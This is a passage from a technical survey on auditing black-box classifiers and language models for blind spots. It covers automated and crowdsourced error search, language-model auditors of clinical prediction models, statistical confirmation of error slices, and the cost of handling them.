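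*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) also objects that when an outside model such as CLIP supplies the description of a slice, that description may have little to do with why the audited model failed. Its tool works on models that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then derive the label from them. An auditor can trace an error to its source by changing one concept and watching the label. A cloud customer cannot do this unless the provider built the model that way and exposes its concepts. The customer can still collect new inputs that fit the description and measure the error rate, which tests whether the slice is real but doesn't explain why the model fails on it.

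### Searching a body of knowledge

Users can ask a language model about almost anything. If an auditor takes the questions from a reference text, the text also supplies the correct answers. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, used Wikipedia in this way, with 7.1 million articles divided into 28.8 million paragraphs. Their method, stochastic error ascent, works as follows:

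1. Choose 40 paragraphs at random from 13 broad categories.
2. Have a language model turn each paragraph into 25 multiple-choice questions, including rephrased versions, and put them to the model under test.
3. Mark every paragraph on which the model gets more than half the questions wrong as a source error, and remove it from the pool.
4. Find the articles whose summaries most resemble the source errors, then the most similar paragraphs within those articles. Choose 40 of these at random as the next batch.
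5. Drop any source error that has stopped leading to others. If the paragraphs reached from it have error rates of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, their average is 0.3, which is below the cutoff of 0.5.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Searching near past errors made a large difference. When Song and colleagues chose every batch at random instead, the overall error rate barely rose. They also compared 2,000 questions from their method, stochastic error ascent, with 2,000 from AutoBencher, which builds difficult tests on given topics. The average error rate over the tested models was 38% with stochastic error ascent and 30% with AutoBencher. They claim to find 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, but this figure is less informative because it compares failed paragraphs with failed tasks.

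The search cost between $29 and $77, depending on the model under test, for 20,000 questions (20 rounds of 40 paragraphs, with 25 questions per paragraph). The total for DeepSeek-V3 was $31.47, almost all of it spent on writing the questions. That model got 42% of the questions wrong in the comparison with AutoBencher. At that rate, 20,000 questions would produce about 8,400 wrong answers at less than 0.4 cents each.

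Bansal and Weld's objection applies here too, because those wrong answers would come from only 800 paragraphs, and many would be the same mistake in different words. The cost per paragraph tested, about 4 cents, is a fairer measure. Reasoning models cost more. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 19.6 million tokens to answer its 20,000 questions, and its answers cost $48, compared with $1.26 for DeepSeek-V3.

Faulty questions could have inflated the error rates, but five students checked 1,000 random questions against the source paragraphs and found no faults. By the rule of three, this gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of all the questions were faulty. The students did not check whether Wikipedia was right.

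A more serious limitation is that many of the errors concern obscure facts, such as which art space held a particular exhibition in 2019. The errors also depend on where the search starts, and when Song and colleagues began with random paragraphs instead of the 13 categories, they found mainly errors about sport. A shop would learn more by searching its own product pages and policies instead of Wikipedia, starting with the subjects its customers ask about most.

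It is also unclear how many of these errors form blind spots that a person could describe. Song and colleagues trained a small classifier on paragraphs from a longer search to predict, from the text alone, whether GPT-4o would fail. It was right only 66–68% of the time. The search also does not use confidence, so an auditor who wants unknown unknowns must add one of the substitutes for a confidence score described earlier.

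Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, address the problem of near-duplicates more directly. Their method writes new questions instead of drawing on a fixed pool, but it decides where to look next with a score much like the bandit's. Each question already asked has the score

p̂ + β √(ln N / n),

where p̂ is the share of its follow-up questions that the model got wrong, n is the number of follow-ups, N is the number for the question it came from, and β sets the weight given to exploration. One branch of the search makes small changes to earlier questions, while another looks for topics unlike any covered so far.

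The stated goal is to maximise Σ min(nₖ, m), where nₖ is the number of failures of kind k and m is a cap. With a cap of 10, fifty failures of one kind count for 10, while ten failures of each of five kinds count for 50. This rewards variety more simply than coverage does, and unlike coverage it also rewards collecting several examples of each kind. The search doesn't maximise this total directly, because the kinds become known only when the failures are grouped at the end. A language model then describes each group using typical failures, borderline failures and the most similar questions that the model under test answered correctly. Those correct answers help show where the problem stops, although Bansal and Weld's utility gives them no value.

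The 12 models got 31–90% of the generated questions wrong across five sets of starting questions. Each question cost less than 10 cents, including writing it, finding the correct answer and judging the response. Each error therefore cost at most about 32 cents for the model and question set with the lowest error rate, and 11 cents for those with the highest. That is much more than Song and colleagues paid per wrong answer, but the questions were more varied than their 25 variations on one paragraph.

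Huang and colleagues found 11 groups of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with two when they grouped its failures on existing benchmarks. However, the grouping step classified 32–51% of failures as noise across the five models for which they report this figure. A customer can therefore expect to pay to find many errors that don't belong to any recognisable blind spot.

Further searching probably brings diminishing returns. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (*The Architecture of Errors*, 2026) suggest that within one fixed use of a language model, the number of distinct kinds of failure grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. At the rate they recommend for planning, finding five more kinds would take about 15 times as many failures. They based that rate on the final totals in published error catalogues and did not track how many kinds turned up as a search went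 on. An auditor can track this by recording how many failures they had collected when each new kind first appeared.

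## Inventing new test inputs, by people and by language models

A search through a pool of inputs can find failures only on those inputs. Attenberg and colleagues mention web pages that express hatred of dwarves or of data miners. Such pages exist, but if a firm's sample includes neither kind, searching it can't reveal that the classifier misses them. Similarly, a shop about to open in Portugal may have no Portuguese reviews to search. In such cases, people or language models can look for new inputs elsewhere or write them.

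New inputs of this kind do not represent the customer's traffic. If the model fails on half of them, the auditor learns that failures exist and what they look like, but not how often users will run into them.

### Paying people to beat the model

Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to find web pages that a classifier would misclassify. The workers could submit any page on the web. The researchers needed several attempts to design the task, and anyone who copies it will probably run into the same problems.

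In the first version, a worker earned 1 cent for every five pages submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Trusted reviewers decided what each page really contained, which took from a few minutes to a few hours. During that time, the workers didn't know whether they were doing well.

The second version showed the classifier's answer immediately, and the worker then decided whether to submit the page. Workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged. Some workers also cheated by submitting random pages and always claiming that the classifier was wrong.

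The researchers therefore created a separate task for each kind of error. In the task for missed hate speech, the system could immediately reject any page that the classifier clearly labelled hateful. Workers no longer gained anything by disputing those labels in the hope that a reviewer would agree.

In the final version, the payment also grew with the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. An error at close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and an error at 75% earned proportionally less. With a flat payment, workers would have had no reason to look for unknown unknowns, because borderline pages would have paid just as well. Workers also got a small bonus for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with little confidence, such as a hateful page with a score of 60%.

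Attenberg and colleagues compared this with a common way of checking a classifier. They divided the range of confidence scores into equal bands and had people label the same number of random pages from each band. Sampling by band finds more errors than a plain random sample because it includes more pages with low confidence.

| Classifier | Errors among workers' submissions | Errors in the banded sample |
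|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | just over 25% | 16% |

The errors the workers found were also more serious. In a quarter of them, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the banded sample were near the decision threshold. The two methods found different kinds of failure. A new classifier trained on the pages from one method did poorly on the errors from the other.

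The percentages in the table aren't quite comparable, because workers saw the classifier's answer first and could drop the pages it got right. Cost is a fairer measure. If 27% of submissions are errors and a quarter of those have 100% confidence, it takes about 15 submissions to find one such error. If a reviewer charges 10 cents a page, checking all 15 costs about $1.50, and the bonuses for the four or so errors among them add at most $2. Each error with 100% confidence therefore costs roughly $3.50 to find. In the earlier hate-speech example, finding each missed page by reading at random cost about $1,900.

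A customer can run the same game against a cloud service, since the game requires only the service's answer and a confidence score. If the API returns no score, the bonus can depend on a substitute described earlier, such as agreement between repeated answers.

### Giving people a rule to contradict

Workers in that game had to guess what might fool the classifier. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) gives workers a hint, a short rule that describes when the model confidently assigns the critical label. For a model that sorts film reviews, the rule might be that any review containing "best" but not "bad" is favourable.

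To obtain the rules, the auditor runs the model on a pool of inputs and fits a decision tree to the model's answers. The tree repeatedly splits the inputs by whether they contain a certain word, and each path through it becomes a rule. The rules are short and don't overlap. This step uses only the model's labels and confidence scores, so a cloud customer can do it.

A worker then receives a review that fits one of the rules and that the model confidently labelled favourable. The worker has three options:

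- If the review is actually unfavourable, report it as an unknown unknown.
- If it is favourable, rewrite it so that it becomes unfavourable but still fits the rule.
- If no such rewrite seems possible, reject the task.

For example, a worker could change "The best film I have seen this year" to "The best part of this film was the end". The new version still contains "best" and not "bad", so the rule predicts that the model will confidently classify it as favourable. The auditor sends it to the model to check whether it does.

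A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to use next. For each rule, it keeps a range of plausible success rates and draws one at random. It then picks the rule whose draw gives the highest expected reward. A rule with few results so far has a wide range and sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm still tries it from time to time.

Vandenhof and Law tested the method on film reviews, Amazon food reviews and text messages that might be spam. As in the earlier experiments, they created blind spots by removing a group of similar examples from the training data. Each unknown unknown added 1 to the method's score, minus a fixed cost for the worker's action. The total scores were 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher than those of Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit for searching a pool. Errors already in the pool and errors that workers invented both made up a substantial part of the total.

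The rules greatly improved the results for the food reviews and text messages but not for the film reviews, where they described the model poorly, with a precision of only 60.7%. Choosing rules with the bandit was not much better than choosing them at random, so a customer could leave the bandit out.

The model in these tests simply adds up a weight for each word, so it is unusually easy to describe with rules about words. A language model also responds to word order and context, so such rules would probably describe it less well. The results on film reviews suggest that the rules would then help less.

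### Submissions that people can't agree on

Rewarding people for fooling a model also encourages them to submit inputs with no clear answer. This happened in CATS4ML, a contest that Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) describe in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*. Google invited people to search Open Images, a public collection of about 9 million pictures, for ones that image-recognition models would label wrongly. The organisers wanted ordinary, unaltered pictures that people could interpret reliably. A submission earned points if human raters disagreed with the average score of several models.

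In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) report that ten people submitted 10,668 different pairs of a picture and a label. On 38.5% of the pairs, fewer than two-thirds of the raters agreed on an answer. For example, raters were divided or unsure about whether "bird" applied to a painting of a bird, a team mascot or a whole roast chicken. Raters judged 8,326 pairs twice, once when asked whether the label fitted the picture and once when asked whether a machine's label was correct. The verdict changed with the wording for 35.8% of these pairs, mostly to or from "ambiguous".

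Of the pairs with a clear answer, 72.8% fooled at least one of six models and 10.8% fooled all six. The models were versions of one Google design, so some overlap was to be expected. Raters blamed visual similarity, such as a bat that looks like a bird, for 55% of the pairs that fooled every model. An auditor who runs such a contest should have several people judge each submission and set aside any they disagree on.

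### Training a model to ask hard questions

Language models can write tests much faster than people can, but a faulty test can look like a failure of the model under test. Huang and colleagues, whose search method appeared in the previous section, warn about ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. They therefore use only questions whose answers can be verified, and let the model that writes the questions search the web and run code to check the answers.

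*ProbeAgent* (2026) applies a similar approach to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. When an agent fails, the system proposes a cause, writes new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the setting, and runs the same agent on them. Some of the new tasks ran without problems but were invalid, and only a separate review caught them.

A model can also learn from experience which questions work. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained a "questioner" to find failures in models that answer questions about pictures. The questioner looks at a picture and writes questions, the target model answers them, and a third model decides whether each question is valid and each answer correct. Only the questioner changes during training. Its reward for a question is

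R = λ₁(d₁ + d₂) · V · (1 − C) − λ₂(1 − V),

where V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. The questioner therefore earns nothing if the target answers correctly and loses points for an invalid question.

The terms d₁ and d₂ reward variety. d₁ is 1 minus the similarity between the new question and the most similar one that the target has already got wrong on the same picture. d₂ is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of recorded questions that begin with the same two words as the new one. If nine recorded questions begin with "How many", d₂ is 0.1 for the next question that does.

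The main test used 1,000 photographs and a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as both questioner and target.

| Questioner | Valid questions that the target got wrong | Distinct skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2% | 109 |
| Best method without this training | 39.9% | 107 |
| Trained | 47.6% | 126 |
| Fine-tuned on known failures, then trained | 50.7% | 109 |
| Trained without the variety terms | 66.7% | 108 |

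The questions from Jain and colleagues' method tested 126 skills, such as reading signs or comparing parts of an object, against 109 for the best alternative. Jain and colleagues conclude that their method found 16% more failures, but these numbers count skills. Without the variety terms (last row), the questioner kept using a few templates that worked and covered fewer skills.

The exact percentages are uncertain because another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers. Human raters agreed with it on 75% of the 1,200 answers they checked.

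The method needs only the target's answers, so in principle it would work on a cloud service. But it queries the target throughout training, and the researchers tested it only on open models with 3–8 billion parameters, which take little compute to run. It also found fewer failures in stronger targets. An 8-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers to only 29.4% of the same small questioner's questions, though a larger questioner raised this to 39.0%.

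During training, the questions also became longer and less natural. One asked about a traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A customer whose users never ask such questions might learn more by having a model without this training write variations of real queries.

### An audit of clinical models by GPT-6 Astra

The methods described so far collect wrong answers one at a time. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave a language model the broader task of working out what a hidden model computes and what is wrong with it. They could check the language model's findings because they had planted the flaws themselves.

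They used records from 19,435 patients in a large stroke trial of the 1990s, with 25 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. They trained eight models on the earlier patients to predict either death within six months or death or dependency at six months. The four model types were logistic regression, a neural network and two types built from decision trees. Each model returned the log-odds of the outcome, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk.

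Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model by adding a function δ to its output, so that f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x). Each copy had one of three flaws:

- **An under-predicted group.** The log-odds fell by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as being female and having lost half the field of vision. A true prediction of 50% would become 27%.
- **A reversed risk factor.** Here δ(x) = −2(f(x) − f(x₀)), where x₀ is the same patient with that factor set to a reference value, such as "not drowsy". If drowsiness raised the log-odds by 1.1 in the original, it lowered them by 1.1 in the copy.
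- **An implausible step.** The log-odds jumped up or down by 1 at an arbitrary point, so that, for example, the predicted risk suddenly dropped after the age of 78.

This produced 32 models, 24 of them flawed. The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which examined each model in three separate sessions. It could write and run code to get predictions for any patients it made up, but it had no access to the weights, other files or the internet. The prompt was to explain the model and list its problems and any unexpected relationships. The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it defined a problem as one of the same three kinds.

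Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first session, and a program applied them. They also checked these sessions for attempts to look inside the hidden models and found none. A typical session took 16 minutes and ran code 12 times. Each run could request many predictions, so a customer who pays per prediction should expect far more than 12 charges.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 sessions (96%). The three sessions on the same model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 23 of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the weakest reversal, of a factor that had changed the log-odds by only 0.29 on average. In 68 of the 69 successful sessions, it listed the planted flaw first.

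Liu and Yang wrote a script to look for the flaws, and it found all 24. It searched combinations of up to three conditions for groups with unusual predictions, checked whether established risk factors changed predictions in the expected direction, and looked for jumps in the average prediction as age, blood pressure or time since the stroke increased. The script had an advantage because Liu and Yang knew what kinds of flaw they had planted and gave the script the list of risk factors, while GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge and devise its own search. But the prompt also listed the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would do if nobody knew what to expect, which is often the customer's position.

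GPT-6 Astra reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 655 (60%) failed, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. A report could fail even if GPT-6 Astra had not made the problem up, because a reported step or group generally had to change the log-odds by at least 0.25 to pass, and a reported reversal had to hold on average. The researchers later sorted the failed reports by whether they could find the reported effect in the model at all.

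| Kind of problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Present but too small | Present for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Group | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real. The 409 small steps all came from models built from decision trees, whose predictions change in steps by design. The median step was 0.15, enough to change a risk of 50% to 54%, but one in eight was smaller than 0.05. Few clinicians would want to read hundreds of such reports.

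Only 15% of the checkable reports described effects that the researchers could not find, but the share rose from 9% for steps to 33% for groups and 55% for wrong directions. Reports that a model treats a risk factor backwards were the least reliable, and they would probably alarm a hospital most.

The order of the list didn't help with models that had no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 sessions on these models. The first problem on the list passed the check in only six of those sessions, and in 11 the researchers could not find it. A customer who doesn't know whether a model has a serious flaw therefore can't assume that the first item is one.

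Liu and Yang recommend that, before anyone reads a report, a program test it by querying the model again. This test needs no correct answers, but it only shows that the model behaves as the report describes. Deciding whether that behaviour is a mistake takes medical knowledge or patient data. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the unflawed models that were not established risk factors. Only 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of factors.

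The study also tested whether access to the weights helped. GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula to imitate each model, and the researchers measured the formula's accuracy with R², where 1 means it reproduces the model's predictions perfectly. For the two unflawed neural networks, the average R² was 0.947 with queries alone and 0.951 with the weights as well. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, language models also did as well without the weights when they audited simulated networks with up to 38,401 weights.

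These models were small, took inputs from a fixed list, and returned exact log-odds. A commercial language model accepts any text and may return no probabilities, so the result is weak evidence about whether inside access would help someone audit one.

### Stopping too soon

Language models do much worse on some other tasks where they must choose their own queries. Ashok, Thomason and May (2026), in *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, hid 741 short Python functions behind an interface and asked models to work out what each one did. A model saw two example input-output pairs, then tried further inputs one at a time. It could revise its explanation after each result, and it stopped when it judged the explanation good enough. Another language model then scored the explanation from 1 to 5.

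The best model, Claude-4-Opus, scored 2 or lower on more than 45% of the functions. Most models did no better with unlimited choice of inputs than with the two examples alone, and even the strongest gained only a little. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

Ashok and colleagues had an AI agent sort the failures of the three strongest models by cause. In 48.7% of failures, the model explored too little: it tried ordinary inputs that fitted its current explanation and stopped before trying one that might have disproved it. Another 43.3% were reasoning errors, in which the model accepted an explanation that contradicted earlier results. For example, one function returned "true" only if a capital letter followed a lower-case one. Claude-4-Opus answered that the function checked for at least one capital letter, although it had already received "false" for "ABC".

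An auditor that stops too soon could find a blind spot but describe it wrongly, for instance by blaming Spanish for failures caused by the length of the reviews. Testing a few short Spanish reviews and long English ones would reveal the mistake.

Telling the models to test extreme values or look for counterexamples did not improve their results, but training helped somewhat. Ashok and colleagues used a second copy of each small model, which could see the right answer, to reward the model for trying informative inputs and for continuing when its explanation was wrong. They then rebuilt each function from the model's explanation and compared the rebuilt function's outputs with the original's. Training raised the share of matching outputs by about 6 percentage points on average.

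A customer can't train a closed model in this way but can use several different ones. Ashok and colleagues took the best result from any model for each function and found that the models together still failed to fully explain about a quarter of the functions. Each model alone failed on far more. This comparison overstates the benefit of using several models, because a customer wouldn't know which explanation was best.

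The clinical audit and the code study differ in too many ways to say for certain why their results were so different. GPT-6 Astra was newer and had a description of the flaws to look for. It could also write code that tested every age from 20 to 100 at once, while the models in the code study had to choose one input at a time. A customer who uses a language model as an auditor should therefore let it run large, systematic tests. Requiring a minimum number of attempts to disprove each finding may also help, although neither study tested this.

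### Choosing between people, scripts and language models

People are the best choice when the right answer depends on sarcasm, slang or local custom. If a language model writes both the question and the answer key, the test may miss mistakes that the language model would also make. People can also supply the correct label along with the input. At the rough cost of $3.50 per error worked out above, finding about 100 errors made with complete confidence would cost $350, though fair pay today would be higher than the 2011 rates.

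A script is better when the auditor can say exactly what kind of failure to look for and the inputs have a regular structure. It costs little to rerun and repeats the same tests, which is useful if the provider may have changed the model. For text, a script can make changes that shouldn't affect the label, such as swapping one customer's name for another in a review, and report any case where the label changes. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct label to see that something is wrong.

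Language models are most useful when the tests must be realistic text or when nobody can list the likely failures in advance. Evidence for the second use is still limited, because the prompt in the successful clinical audit already named the kinds of flaw. The language models' findings also need checking, with a script for claims about how the tested model behaves, and by a person or against a reliable document for claims about the right answer.

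The shop about to open in Portugal could use all three. It might ask a language model for 500 Portuguese reviews that vary in slang, length and mix of praise and complaint, and have native speakers label them. It could then pay those speakers a bonus for writing reviews that the service gets confidently wrong. If many of the errors involved faint praise, for example, a script could insert similar phrases into hundreds of other reviews and record which labels changed.

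## Confirming a suspected blind spot and acting on it

Every search method so far leaves the auditor with a list of suspected blind spots, many of which will be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs on which an object detector did badly and described where it seemed to fail, for example on "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected photographs that fitted each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, only 70 (51%) were right, meaning that accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that object in general.

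Descriptions of groups from Domino were right 73% of the time and those from PlaneSpot 49%, compared with 35% when the students saw a random selection of the model's errors. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a group's 20 photographs were no more reliable, at 60%, than descriptions of all groups from the two tools, at 61%. This may be because a group can leave out the model's successes on the same subject, as in the earlier zebra example. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the tools' groups.

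### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Chance alone can make a group of inputs look like a blind spot. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of inputs of every kind, so it has no blind spots, and an auditor divides 2,000 labelled inputs into 40 groups of 50. Each group would contain about five errors on average. The chance that a particular group contains ten or more is only 2.5%, but the chance that at least one of the 40 does is 63%. An auditor who looks only at the worst group will therefore probably see an error rate of 20% or more, at least twice the true rate.

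Longer lists make this worse. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. If it accepts any result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, about 100 hypotheses will pass even if all of them are false. Language models easily produce long lists. In the clinical audit by Liu and Yang, GPT-6 Astra listed a median of 58 unexpected relationships per session on models without a planted flaw.

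Selection also makes real blind spots look worse than they are. A group usually tops the list partly because the model does badly on it and partly because of bad luck in the sample, and the bad luck won't repeat on new inputs.

### Testing a fixed list of suspects

JANUS, a procedure from Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, deals with both problems. It uses the "lift" of a property, which is the error rate on inputs that have the property minus the error rate on inputs that don't. The auditor proceeds as follows:

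1. Write down the properties to test, each with a yes-or-no answer for every input, such as "longer than 200 words". If earlier errors suggested a property, those errors must not be part of the data used in the next steps.
2. Split the labelled inputs into a discovery half and a holdout half.
3. Calculate the lift of every property on the discovery half.
4. Make decoys. To make one, pick a property at random, shuffle its yes and no answers among the inputs, and calculate the lift again. The decoy has as many yes answers as the original, but any link with the errors is now accidental.
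5. Use the decoys to set a threshold t, and keep each property whose lift is at least t in either direction.
6. Recalculate the lift of those properties on the holdout half. Report a property only if the lift has the same sign as before and is at least 10 percentage points, and if there are enough inputs both with and without the property.

For step 5, let L be the number of properties and K the number of decoys, and let R(t) and D(t) be how many of each have a lift of at least t. The estimated share of false discoveries among the properties that pass is

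(L/K) · D(t) / max(1, R(t)).

The auditor uses the lowest threshold t at which an estimated 10% or less of the passing properties passed by chance. Suppose there are 10 properties and 200 decoys. At a threshold of 15 points, seven properties and 32 decoys pass. If 32 of 200 decoys pass by chance, about 1.6 of 10 properties should too. The estimate is therefore 1.6/7, or 23%, which is too high. At 20 points, six properties and 12 decoys pass. The estimate is 0.6/6, or 10%, so the six properties go on to the holdout check.

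Repantis and colleagues tried this on 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a project's renewal code in a set of linked tables. In half of the questions, one table linked the project directly to its code. In the other half, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. The model got 58 questions wrong, and 52 of those required the longer chain. It often failed on these because it returned an intermediate entry, such as the vendor. Six of the ten properties passed both checks.

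| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Lift, discovery half | Lift, holdout half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain and indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question and confusingly similar rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain and confusingly similar rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
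| Long chain and tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five of these six properties all involve long chains, and the sixth describes questions on which the model did better, so they should not be counted as six blind spots. Some of the combinations are no harder than long chains alone. For example, long chains in running text had an error rate of 57.5%, which is lower than the rate for long chains overall, so that property passed only because long chains are hard. Before reporting a combination, an auditor should compare its error rate with those of its parts.

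The researchers also tested samples from two public benchmarks. The first sample had 150 questions and seven properties, and the second had 115 questions and 41 properties. No property passed the discovery stage on either sample, but SliceLine, a tool that searches for groups with high error rates, still found groups with error rates of 55–57% on the first and 85–93% on the second.

A separate analysis of the second benchmark shows that a large difference can shrink on new data. Of 34 properties, 20 had a lift of at least 10 points on the discovery half. Only one of these, having many names and similar phrases, passed an ordinary significance test. The error rate on questions with this property was 36 points lower on the discovery half, but the difference was only 5 points on the holdout half.

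### Shuffling compared with a standard correction

For long lists of properties, the auditor can use an existing statistical method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor calculates a p-value for each property, which is the share of all possible shuffles that give a lift at least as large as the real one. They then rank the p-values from smallest to largest and find the highest rank r at which the p-value is at most qr/L, where q is the false discovery rate they will accept and L is the number of properties. All the properties up to that rank pass. With ten properties and q at 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.025 and 0.028 and the rest are large, all three properties pass, because the third meets its limit even though the second doesn't.

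At the same 10% setting, this procedure picked the same six properties as JANUS on the table questions and none on the benchmarks. To compare false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so any property reported was a false alarm. After the holdout check, JANUS still reported at least one property in 2.6–8.5% of these runs, and Benjamini–Hochberg did so in 1.4–1.6%. JANUS did worst on the benchmark with 41 properties and only 100 decoys, where using 1,000 decoys cut its false alarms from 8.4% to 3.7%. An auditor who can calculate p-values should therefore prefer Benjamini–Hochberg and keep the holdout check, which removed most of the false alarms under both methods.

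Other methods suit groups that overlap, such as long reviews and Spanish reviews. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of groups, but it misses many real differences. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) accounts for the overlap by resampling the data many times to estimate how large the biggest difference tends to be by chance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) provides statistical guarantees without resampling, so it runs faster.

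### What a small audit misses

An audit that finds nothing may have been too small. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the sizes they had used. In each simulation, one property raised the error rate above a base of 40%, and the others had no effect. The table shows how often JANUS confirmed the property that had an effect.

| Inputs in each half | Properties | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 15-point difference | Difference confirmed about 80% of the time |
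|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 80 | 10 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| 75 and 75 | 7 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| 55 and 60 | 41 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

We can therefore conclude almost nothing about differences of 5 to 15 points from the empty reports on the two benchmarks. If a supplier says that an audit of 150 questions found no weak spots, the customer should ask how large a weak spot had to be for the audit to detect it.

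An auditor can estimate in advance how many holdout inputs they need. If p is the error rate without the property, δ the true lift, c the smallest lift worth reporting and π the share of inputs with the property, an 80% chance of passing the holdout check takes about

n = 0.71/(δ − c)² × [(p + δ)(1 − p − δ)/π + p(1 − p)/(1 − π)].

In the shop example, the service gets 8% of English reviews and 20% of Spanish ones wrong. With c at 10 points and equal numbers of reviews in each language, the formula gives a total of about 830 reviews. If only 5% of the reviews were in Spanish, as in a random sample of the shop's traffic, the total would be about 5,800. Lowering c to 5 points cuts the total for equal numbers to about 70, but with so few reviews, a property with no effect would pass the holdout check about one time in five. These figures exclude the discovery stage, so the whole audit needs more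 inputs.

An auditor with only one suspicion can skip the discovery stage, collect a new balanced sample, and compare the two error rates, as in the audits of face analysis and speech recognition.

### How often the model fails in use

A customer who has confirmed that a slice is worse than average still doesn't know how much harm it does. The error rate seen during the search isn't a reliable estimate, because every search method steers towards errors. If the shop's auditor labelled 60 reviews containing faint praise and the service got 42 of them wrong, the 70% error rate reflects how the auditor chose the reviews as much as how the service handles faint praise. The holdout error rate is less biased, but it still tends to be slightly too high, because a slice is reported only if its holdout lift is large enough.

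To confirm a suspected blind spot, the auditor takes a fresh random sample from the slice. This requires a rule that automatically identifies requests in the slice, such as a language detector, a list of phrases, or a low-cost model that answers a yes-or-no question about each request. The auditor runs the rule over all recent traffic, counts the matches, and has people label 100 of them chosen at random. If the service is wrong on 40, the estimated error rate in the slice is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 50%. If the rule matches 30 of every 1,000 requests, these errors affect 0.03 × 40%, or 1.2%, of all traffic.

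The estimate covers only the requests that the rule catches, so some rejected requests are also worth reading to see what the rule misses. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that several answers to one prompt often share the same mistake, so the 100 labels should come from 100 different requests.

### Refusing, rerouting and reviewing

Dey and colleagues show why correcting the confidence scores can fail to make the usual cutoff send more of these errors to a reviewer. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.9 on every answer and is right 80% of the time, and all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Changing every score to 0.8 makes the scores accurate on average, but it only lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. Every answer still has the same score, so no cutoff can separate the wrong answers from the right ones, but a rule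 that picks out the affected questions can.

Once the customer has such a rule, choosing how to handle the slice is mostly arithmetic. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 requests fall in the slice, the model is wrong on 40% of them, and each error costs $50. Those 12 errors cost $600, or $20 per request in the slice. An alternative is better if it costs less than $20 per request, including the cost of any remaining errors. The table compares some alternatives, using invented figures for the second model and for refusals.

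| What happens to the 30 requests | Assumption | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers as before | 40% wrong | $600 |
| A person reviews each answer for $2 | Catches every error | $60 |
| A person reviews each answer for $2 | Catches 70% of errors | $240 |
| Another model answers | 25% wrong | $375 plus its fee |
| The product declines to answer | Each refusal costs $5 in lost business | $150 |

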